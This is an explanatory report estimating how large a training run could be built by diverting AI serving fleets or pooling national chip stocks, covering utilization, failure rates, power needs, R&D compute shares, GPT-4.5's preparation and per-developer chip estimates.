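# How large a training run could be assembled from AI serving capacity, and how fast

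## How serving and training use the same chips

Companies that offer AI models to the public run them on large fleets of specialized processors called AI chips or accelerators. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia; others are Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) or Amazon's Trainium chips. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, or serving, and the chips a company uses for it are its serving fleet. Producing a new model is called training. Most of these chips can do either job, so a company could in principle switch part of its serving fleet from serving customers to one very large training run. The training compute it would gain this way, without buying new chips, is its reserve.

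The question is how much training compute a company or government could get from chips already installed, how quickly, and at what cost. Regulators have as much reason to ask this as companies planning their next model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Such a rule works differently if companies can sharply increase their training compute without new hardware.

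### Serving

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Beam, a model from the company Reflection, has 501 billion weights (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). When a user sends a prompt, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The chips then combine the numbers that represent those tokens with the weights, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers.

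*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), written from the perspective of chip designers at Google, describes two phases of serving a model. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, and their speed is usually limited by arithmetic. Then, in decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before. At each decode step, the chips must again read weights from memory, along with stored intermediate results for the text so far.

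During decode, reading the model's weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that decode performs only about two operations per byte of weights read, which leaves most of a data-center GPU's arithmetic units idle. The imbalance has grown. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Operators reduce the problem by processing many users' requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them.

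Training can use far more of a chip's arithmetic units than serving does. An estimate of the reserve should therefore start from the number of chips in the fleet and their speed, because counting only the operations they perform for customers would make the reserve look too small.

A serving fleet is also divided into limited groups of chips, each of which runs one copy of the model and answers its own share of the requests. If one group fails, the others keep running.

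### Training

Training begins with the same calculation as serving. The chips run the model over a batch of text and predict each next token, which is called the forward pass. They then compare the predictions with the actual text and work backward through the model to find how each weight should change to improve the predictions. This list of adjustments is called the gradient. An optimizer program applies the adjustments, and the next training step starts from the new weights.

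Training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of reading or producing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual count as two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, for a total of six. In a sparse model such as Beam, which uses only 23.4 billion of its weights for any one token, only those weights count. Training also takes more memory per weight. Reflection's engineers kept a second, 32-bit copy of Beam's weights during training, as well as the optimizer's records, and a finished model needs neither to answer questions.

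The differences between serving and training are ones of quantity. One chip can do both because both jobs consist largely of the same multiplications. Prefill in particular resembles training, since it handles all the tokens of a text at once. Ma and Patterson observed in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for serving language models, and that versions meant for inference had historically been scaled-down training systems.

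In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training and serving: the TPU 8t for training, with more arithmetic speed, and the TPU 8i for serving, with faster memory. In the company's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat wrote that both can run various workloads, and that specialization improves efficiency. A fleet of serving chips could therefore still be used for training, though it would be slower than a training cluster bought for the same money. Google planned to make the new chips generally available only later in 2026, so they are probably still a small share of installed chips.

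The way the chips have to cooperate changes more between serving and training. In synchronous training, the standard method, the chips divide each batch among themselves, exchange results within every step, and wait for one another before continuing. The networks that carry these exchanges are a large part of what separates a training cluster from a collection of chips. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on finding faults in synchronous training runs, points out that one delayed or failed component can leave many healthy chips idle.

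Failures are routine at this scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) estimates the average time between failures in a cluster by dividing the average time between failures of one chip by the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of a million chips has a failure about every half minute. One failure per chip per year may be somewhat pessimistic. *SCOUT* cites a cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs that had 100 to 230 critical failures a week, or one per chip every 43 to 100 weeks. Beam's first phase of training, on 6,144 chips, needed 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, or one for every 3.6 years of chip time. Even at that rate, a million-chip run would stop about every two minutes.

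Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, needs less of this lock-step cooperation. It generates much of its training data by running the model, which is also what serving does. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) report in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that this generation takes from 49% to over 90% of the time in a synchronous training step, and that it runs on the same software engines that serve customers. For Beam, Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to generate attempts for every chip that updated the weights, so about four-fifths of the chips in the reinforcement learning phase were doing something close to serving.

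### The size of a training run

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP because writers often use nearly the same abbreviation for both.

The research group Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's rated top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure covers only arithmetic speed, so two fleets with the same H100e can differ a good deal in memory and in the networks between their chips.

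No training run reaches its chips' top speed. Utilization is the share of that speed a run does reach, calculated as the number of tokens processed per second times the FLOP each token requires, divided by the top speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40% and lists 46% for PaLM, an older Google model trained on 6,144 chips. Reflection trained Beam on the same number of chips and got 21% during steady operation. PaLM was dense, meaning that it used every weight to process every token. A sparse model like Beam does less arithmetic for each weight it has to store and move, which probably explains part of the gap.

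Goodput, which measures a separate loss, is the share of a cluster's time spent on useful training steps rather than on failures, restarts and waiting. Beam's was 77% over that whole first phase and 92% in its last days, after the engineers had fixed several faults. Google says it designed the TPU 8t to exceed 97%. In the Google team's simulations at a much larger scale, a single synchronous run on 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year, had a goodput of 27%. This rose to 58% when the software could drop the failed chips and continue with the rest.

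The size of a run then follows from a short formula, which also appears in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025):

**run size = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × seconds**

Take one million H100e. This is a realistic number, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total compute at about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. With 40% utilization and 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the result is

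1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

An H100e stands for a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic could be up to twice as large, about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the same chips in the same time. The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so it would count the larger figure. It is less certain that a developer could use the extra speed. Reflection trained Beam mainly in 16-bit arithmetic and kept the most sensitive parts in 32-bit.

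The formula holds up reasonably well against a real case. Beam has 23.4 billion active weights and processed 23.8 trillion tokens in its first phase. At six FLOP per weight per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same phase can be estimated from the hardware. It used 6,144 chips, each capable of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 21.9 days. Average utilization was 18%, including the slow periods after restarts, and goodput was 77%, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9%, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

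Beam's figures also show how much the 40% matters. If a million H100e did no better than Beam on utilization and goodput, 100 days would yield 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the first result. The same fleet could therefore yield roughly 1 to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, assuming the chips can work together at all. Even the low figure is more than 300 times the size of Beam's first phase.

Total compute is proportional to running time as well as to the number of chips, so two million chips do as much computation in 50 days as one million do in 100, if they run equally well. If a fleet switches to training gradually, its total compute is the sum of the formula's results for each period. Suppose that half of the million chips start at once and the other half start on day 50. The run then reaches 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by day 100 instead of 3.5 × 10²⁷, and needs another 25 days to reach the full total.

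### Owning, renting and controlling chips

The owner of a chip, the company that rents it and the company that decides what it does can be three different parties. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google owns an enormous fleet, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use only part of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google expected just over half of its 2026 machine-learning computing capacity to go to its cloud business.

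A chip counts toward a developer's reserve only if the developer can stop the chip's present work and start a training run on it. Developers often have this control over chips they rent, but not always. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Anthropic pays for the chips behind those services, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. But a developer may have no operational control over such chips, which would prevent it from moving them to research. They count toward Anthropic's serving capacity, but perhaps not toward its reserve.

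A company can also own chips that are unavailable for its own training runs. SpaceX, which has an AI laboratory called SpaceXAI, owns Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs. Since May 2026 it has rented the whole site to Anthropic. While that contract runs, Anthropic could use the chips in a training run and SpaceXAI could not. A government with legal power over SpaceX might be able to claim them from either company.

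## The case that pooled fleets could train far larger models

Google owns the most AI chips of any company, about a quarter of the world's total. Each owner splits its chips among several jobs, so the largest training runs use only a small part of that total. If one organization could direct all the chips to a single run, that run could be many times larger than any company could manage alone, without making new chips. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to one company's reserve of chips, but most numerical versions of this argument are about a whole country.

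AI compute is spread across many users. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to running smaller developers' models, serving other cloud customers, and selecting posts and advertisements for social media feeds.

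### The forecast of a national project

The best-known early version of the argument was a political forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the government's relationship with the laboratories would be something like the Defense Department's with Boeing, rather than outright nationalization.

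Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a national effort were security and command. He thought that startups could not protect such a powerful system from foreign spies, and that no chief executive should control it. He saw pooling as a further advantage, since a national effort could "use every GPU we can find". He modeled cooperation with allies on the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly combined their countries' resources to develop nuclear weapons.

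In another chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner extended the growth trend of the largest training clusters to about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 10 million in 2028. He estimated that the AI chips made in 2024 amounted to 5 to 10 million H100e, and pointed out that they would almost fill the 2028 cluster if they all went to one place instead of being divided among many buyers. Epoch AI's later figures imply about 5 million, which would have filled half of that cluster.

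*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits the essays with bringing the idea from Silicon Valley into the mainstream. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation.

### Two routes to one very large run

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate so far of what such a project could train. Berg and Ho neither predict nor recommend a project. They suppose that the US government starts one, pools private chips, and spends as large a share of national income on it as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program took at its peak. They also assume political support, so that only physical limits matter.

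They estimate that a training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the size of the run behind Grok 3, which they took to be the largest up to July 2025, and nearly 10,000 times that of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had concluded that ordinary commercial growth could probably produce a run of that size by 2030.

They get there in two ways. One starts from a budget. At the peak of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8% of US GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today. (Aschenbrenner put Apollo's peak at 0.4%.) Berg and Ho let the project spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which works out to about $45,000 per H100. Each year after that, it buys 30% more. With the doubled speed of 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization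 for 100 days, the result is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The budget would buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s.

The other route starts from the chips American companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho multiplied Nvidia's data-center revenue by the US share of the world's AI compute and depreciated the hardware over four years. This gave about $99 billion of US training hardware in mid-2025. They extended the revenue trend, which added about $230 billion of hardware a year on average. By the end of 2027 the total would be 27 million H100e, and the government would combine all of it in one project.

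They say that these chips could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but their own assumptions give a smaller figure:

27,000,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.85 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The chips would need 65% utilization to reach 3 × 10²⁹, or about 160 days at 40% utilization. This error does not change the headline figure, since 1.85 rounds to 2.

### The power check

A lack of electricity could still prevent such a run, so Berg and Ho tested the hardest case, with all 27 million H100e at one site. They calculated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than the 5.7 GW New York City uses on average. They judged this feasible because companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to enlarge sites under construction in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania.

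The 7.4 GW estimate is almost certainly too low. Berg and Ho start from the power draw of an H100 server, allow for cooling and for more efficient future chips, and then multiply by 40% utilization. But a chip running at 40% utilization still draws far more than 40% of its full power. Without the utilization multiplier, the estimate is about 18.5 GW.

Later figures support the larger number, 18.5 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from January 2026, puts their power needs at over 10 GW, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. Berg and Ho's 7.4 GW allows less than 0.3 kilowatts per H100e, while 18.5 GW allows almost 0.7. OpenAI's fleet had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, although newer chips need less power for the same speed.

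Building a single site looks much harder at 18.5 GW. It would take more than twice the new gas capacity planned for 2027. Expanding Homer City to that size would use about 29% of Pennsylvania's generating capacity, compared with the 6% Berg and Ho expected.

Supporters of pooling can reasonably reply that the chips can stay where they are. Chips already in service have power at their present sites, and a project would have to find 18.5 GW in one place only if it moved them all there. The problem would instead be finding networks and training methods that let a single run work across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that such a run could work, and that the conventional belief in one large contiguous cluster is wrong.

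### What pooling adds by itself

Much of the 500-fold increase would have happened without pooling. In mid-2025 the US had $99 billion of the relevant hardware, and Berg and Ho expected companies to add roughly $600 billion more by the end of 2027, so most of the chips in their pool did not yet exist. The largest training runs were also growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, they would have become about 50 times larger between Grok 3's release in February 2025 and the end of 2027 without any government project. The project accounts for the remaining factor of ten.

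In a note, Berg and Ho consider the effect of pooling alone. If the government only merged the existing owners' compute, and the same share of it went into the largest run as before, the largest project would have four to five times as much compute. Runs are growing fourfold a year, so this is worth about one year of progress, which is also Berg and Ho's estimate.

The remaining factor of about two presumably comes from giving nearly the whole pool to one run. Companies do not do this with their own chips because they have customers to serve and experiments to run. The estimate therefore includes both the gain from combining different owners' chips and the gain from dropping other work. A single company using its reserve could get only the second gain.

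The gain from merging looks slightly larger in more recent data. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025, all US chips together had roughly five to seven times OpenAI's compute.

That multiple may shrink, because a merger would add less as the leading company gathers more compute on its own. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry. In its illustration, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year hold about 80% within five years.

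### How the projection has held up

The industry has bought chips faster than Berg and Ho projected. Buyers worldwide had received about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* reports that the five main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through September 2026, suppliers delivered another 22 million in those nine months, bringing the world total to about 42 million. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. Applying that rate to the roughly 16 million H100e delivered by September 2025 gives the same total.

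At 72%, the US share would be about 30 million H100e, already more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. This comparison overstates the industry's lead a little, because their projection covered only Nvidia's chips, not Google's, and Nvidia made up about two-thirds of recent shipments. The US had perhaps 20 million H100e of Nvidia chips by September 2026 and would pass 27 million early in 2027, most of a year ahead of the projection. These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates have ranges spanning a factor of about two, and that chips may not start running until some time after delivery.

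Investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the $244 billion that Berg and Ho used as their Apollo-scale benchmark for a national effort. A government that spent at that level now would add only about a quarter to what companies already spend. It could gain much more computing power by directing the use of the chips they have bought.

No single site has more than a small fraction of the country's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in November 2026, had a target of about 1.4 million H100e. Even at that size, it would hold less than 5% of the US total. This is the strongest evidence for pooling, because on paper the country already has enough chips for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

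### The premises

To get from that chip count to a trained model, four things have to be true.

The first is that there are as many chips as the estimates suggest and that one authority can direct them. The pool includes chips of different ages from several makers, owned and rented by many parties.

The chips must also be able to work together. Berg and Ho apply 40% utilization to the whole pool, which assumes that 27 million H100e would run as smoothly as a few thousand. Pooled fleets could still train far larger models if they performed much worse than this. At the utilization and goodput that Reflection achieved with Beam, in 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is a sixth of the headline figure, but still about 80 times the compute used to train Grok 3. If distant sites cannot usefully share a run, however, the largest site or group of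 nearby sites would limit the size of the run.

A 100-day run is of limited use in an emergency if preparing for it takes a year. Berg and Ho concede that large increases in scale usually require smaller trial runs first, to find faults before they become expensive. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. They also note that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips. That would badly damage a plan that relies on buying chips, but do less harm to one that relies on chips already in American data centers.

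Finally, the chips must be worth more in training than in the work they do now. Aschenbrenner could assume this because he was describing a government that saw AGI as a matter of national survival. A company would have to weigh the value of a larger model against the loss of the customers it turned away.

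## The case that the reserve is smaller or less useful than it looks

AI developers use less than half of their research compute for the final training runs that produce the models they release. A company that wanted a larger final run could usually get it by pausing some of its research, without turning away any customers. Companies seldom do this, which suggests that the size of the final run is not what limits them most. A developer or government that did want a giant run would find that some of the chips in the pooling estimates are not running yet, most are scattered over many sites, and a sudden jump in scale takes long preparation.

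### What developers spend on final runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of three developers' final runs with their total spending on R&D compute. R&D compute is all the computing used to develop models: experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, training models that are never released, and the final runs themselves.

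Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for the third, OpenAI, which drew on press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024.

The Chinese companies did not report what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated the costs. They took the FLOP used to train each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to chip-hours by assuming roughly 15% to 35% utilization, with lower utilization for reinforcement learning. They then multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Because companies pay for a model's development some months before its release, they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

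| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three shares are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosure leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its true share is probably somewhat below 12.3%. OpenAI's share depends on a guess about how it spread out its costs. Press reports gave $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion as one year's portion of a research compute cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed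 two years, and so counted $2 billion for research compute. With four years, total R&D compute would be $7 billion and the share about 7%.

These are shares of spending, which understate final runs' share of the computation because experiments waste more chip time. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of the FLOP. That is still a small minority, and only much larger errors would overturn the result.

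### Experiments as the nearer source of chips

For every dollar that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, it spent about nine on other R&D and a little under four on serving its own users. Other R&D was therefore more than twice as large a source of extra training compute as serving, and it was easier to use, since OpenAI could pause experiments without breaking promises to customers.

The 10% is an average over a year, but a final run uses many chips for a few months, so OpenAI could not necessarily have made its largest run ten times bigger by stopping its experiments. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI trained in 2024, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It also estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later, which suggests perhaps 200,000 in mid-2024. GPT-4.5 would then have occupied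 between a fifth and a half of the company's chips during training. If OpenAI had stopped everything else, including serving, the run could have been two to five times larger over the same months.

The balance between research and serving has also been changing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, and media reports put its total cloud compute spending that year at $16 billion. If both numbers are right, the R&D share fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to a little over half. The serving fleet matters more as a reserve than it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, though OpenAI would still draw on its research compute first.

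Taking chips from research also means running fewer experiments, which developers use to learn which methods will work in their next model. A company that halts its experiments for a giant run gets a larger version of something it already knows how to make.

### Why OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The company chose a smaller final run even though it had more chips than before.

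Epoch AI explains this by the difference between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, it learns to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason step by step made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training gets the same results as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old post-training.

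Epoch AI argues that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or time for, as well as post-training data it did not have. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. A larger block of chips for the final run would have solved only the shortage of compute for experiments.

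This is good evidence about 2025 but weaker for later years, because Epoch AI itself expected the lull to be short. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute, and that developers could then expand it only by using more training compute in total. It predicted that GPT-6, then unreleased, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

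### What the jump to GPT-4.5 involved

OpenAI meant GPT-4.5 to be a tenfold step up from GPT-4. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on a recorded conversation in which team members described the work, the project began about two years before that conversation, when the company knew that a large new cluster was coming. Preparation for the run started about a year before it began.

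Much of that year went into what the team called derisking runs, large trial runs that were still smaller than the final one. According to the consultancy Timewell, OpenAI started from a configuration it knew to be stable and tested step by step whether new techniques kept working as the scale grew. Trial runs are necessary because an improvement that helps a small model can fade or do harm in a large one. Finding this out halfway through a final run would waste months of work on tens of thousands of chips.

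The trial runs did not catch every problem, and OpenAI started the final run with some known ones unsolved. At one point the run was projected to take about two years. New hardware failed often at first. *GPT 4.5*, an annotated collection of quotations from the conversation, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several. He also said that the software used for GPT-4 could not have handled the run unchanged, and that scaling up another tenfold would need much better ways of working around failures.

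One fault shows why scale itself causes trouble. The run crashed about once in every hundred or thousand steps, which is rare enough to ignore in a short experiment. The team eventually traced the crashes to a simple summing function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, although this explanation had received the fewest votes when the engineers voted on likely causes. Most users never trigger that part of the code. Fixing it also cured several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

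Epoch AI thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025. If preparation began in spring 2023, the final run took up at most about a quarter of the time from then to release. Extra chips could have shortened the final run and perhaps the trial runs, but they would have done little to shorten the debugging, the design work or the period between the end of training and release. The notes also quote a remark that the model took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

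Data was a further limit. The team said that OpenAI had mostly been short of compute through GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 it had become short of data in some respects. This shortage gets worse at larger scales, because a developer can use more compute only by enlarging the model, the data or both. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical run with 4 trillion active weights and 2,000 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, that run would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a quarter of the run that Berg and Ho thought a national project could manage. Even at that size, it would need more than 60 times the 30 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth.

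GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers long term. A company that diverted its serving fleet to train a much larger model would have the same fleet afterward, but the new model would need more chips for each answer. OpenAI's technical paper initially stated that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but the company deleted that sentence within hours.

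OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, drew a more favorable conclusion. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm", because the model performed as expected for a tenfold increase in scale. Both readings can be true, since the increase worked but took about two years.

### Chips on paper and room at single sites

Estimates of a national pool usually start from chip sales. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, because installation takes three to six months after a sale. An estimate based on sales would therefore have been 25% to 65% too large, and the error will stay large as long as the industry keeps growing this fast.

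The running chips are also spread across many sites. Epoch AI found that 13 large American data centers held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents in late 2025, roughly 15% of all those delivered worldwide. A government that took over all 13 would have had only that share, and would still have had to link the sites to use it for a single training run.

Developers may not need to link data centers for the runs they are planning. In *What you need to know about AI data centers* (November 2025), Epoch AI's best guess was that companies would keep training at single sites until late 2027, though it said this was far from clear, since spreading a run across sites makes it easier to use spare electricity. xAI had trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100e, and the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Two more years at that rate would call for 2.5 million H100e, about half the number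 planned for Microsoft's Fairwater data center, which is intended for OpenAI.

A year later the forecast was holding up. On the same trend, the largest run of late 2026 would need about 500,000 H100e, well under the 1.4 million planned for Colossus 2. But the largest site doubles in size every seven months, or a little more than triples each year, so if runs really grew fivefold a year they would eventually outgrow it. Until then, a developer that keeps to the trend has little need to train on its serving fleet, and the reserve matters mainly to someone who wants a run years ahead of the trend.

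### What a developer in a hurry could skip

A government that believed it was in a race might want that, and it could accept waste that no company would. If it put ten times the usual number of chips into a run and got a third of the usual work from each, the run would still be more than three times the usual size.

It could also skip much of the research by repeating a proven recipe, meaning a combination of model design, data and training settings, at a larger size. OpenAI's staff said that retraining a model like GPT-4 had become far more manageable once they had built GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu looked for a similar effect among companies that follow the leaders, which can copy methods and so should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but the difference mostly disappears when Hailuo is excluded, and Z.ai's share does not fit. Even a company that learned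 a rival's methods at once would need perhaps three months for the training run, according to Epoch AI.

Repeating a training recipe at the same size is easier than scaling it up. GPT-4.5 is the closest known case of scaling up, and it took a long time to prepare partly because OpenAI chose to add new techniques. A developer in a hurry could leave those out and skip much of the testing. But it would still face the hardware failures and rare software faults that come with using more chips, which caused a good part of the trouble with GPT-4.5.

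The small share of spending that goes to final runs is a strong argument against expecting a run as large as the whole fleet, but a much weaker one against the reserve having any value, because the reserve need not go into a single run. Generating artificial data and letting a model attempt tasks for reinforcement learning are both much easier to spread over separate groups of chips than pre-training is, and Epoch AI expects them to take much of the compute in future training. Many experiments are also small enough to fit on separate clusters. If OpenAI lacked the compute to test post-training on a larger model in 2025, chips from its serving fleet could have supplied some of it.

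### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to six points:

- **How many chips count.** Chips awaiting installation or committed to other work could leave the usable number well below the headline.
- **Whether the chips can work together.** Berg and Ho assume that they can, and skeptics of pooling doubt it.
- **How much preparation a jump in scale needs.** OpenAI spent about a year on a tenfold step. Supporters of pooling have to show that a tested recipe would cut this to a few months, and no public example does so yet.
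- **Whether there is enough data.** Artificial data might fill the gap, and a serving fleet is well suited to producing it. Its quality at hundreds of trillions of tokens is unknown.
- **What the extra compute is best used for.** A larger final run competes with more experiments and more reinforcement learning, and in 2025 OpenAI preferred those.
- **What the lost service is worth.** A government may care much less than a company about lost customers, so the same chips can be a large reserve for a state and a small one for the company that operates them.

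## How much serving capacity is installed, and what it could train

No leading AI developer publishes a count of the chips it uses, so researchers estimate the number from electrical power, cloud bills, chip makers' sales and satellite images. Epoch AI published the fullest set of estimates in September 2026. They cover all the chips that five developers were using for research, training and serving at the end of 2025, whoever owned them.

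| Developer | H100e, median | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | A share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | A share of Meta's chips |
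| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chips at its two main sites |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because SpaceX, a publicly traded company, has said how many chips its main sites hold.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 GW of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Converting these figures to computing speed requires guessing which chips used the power, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

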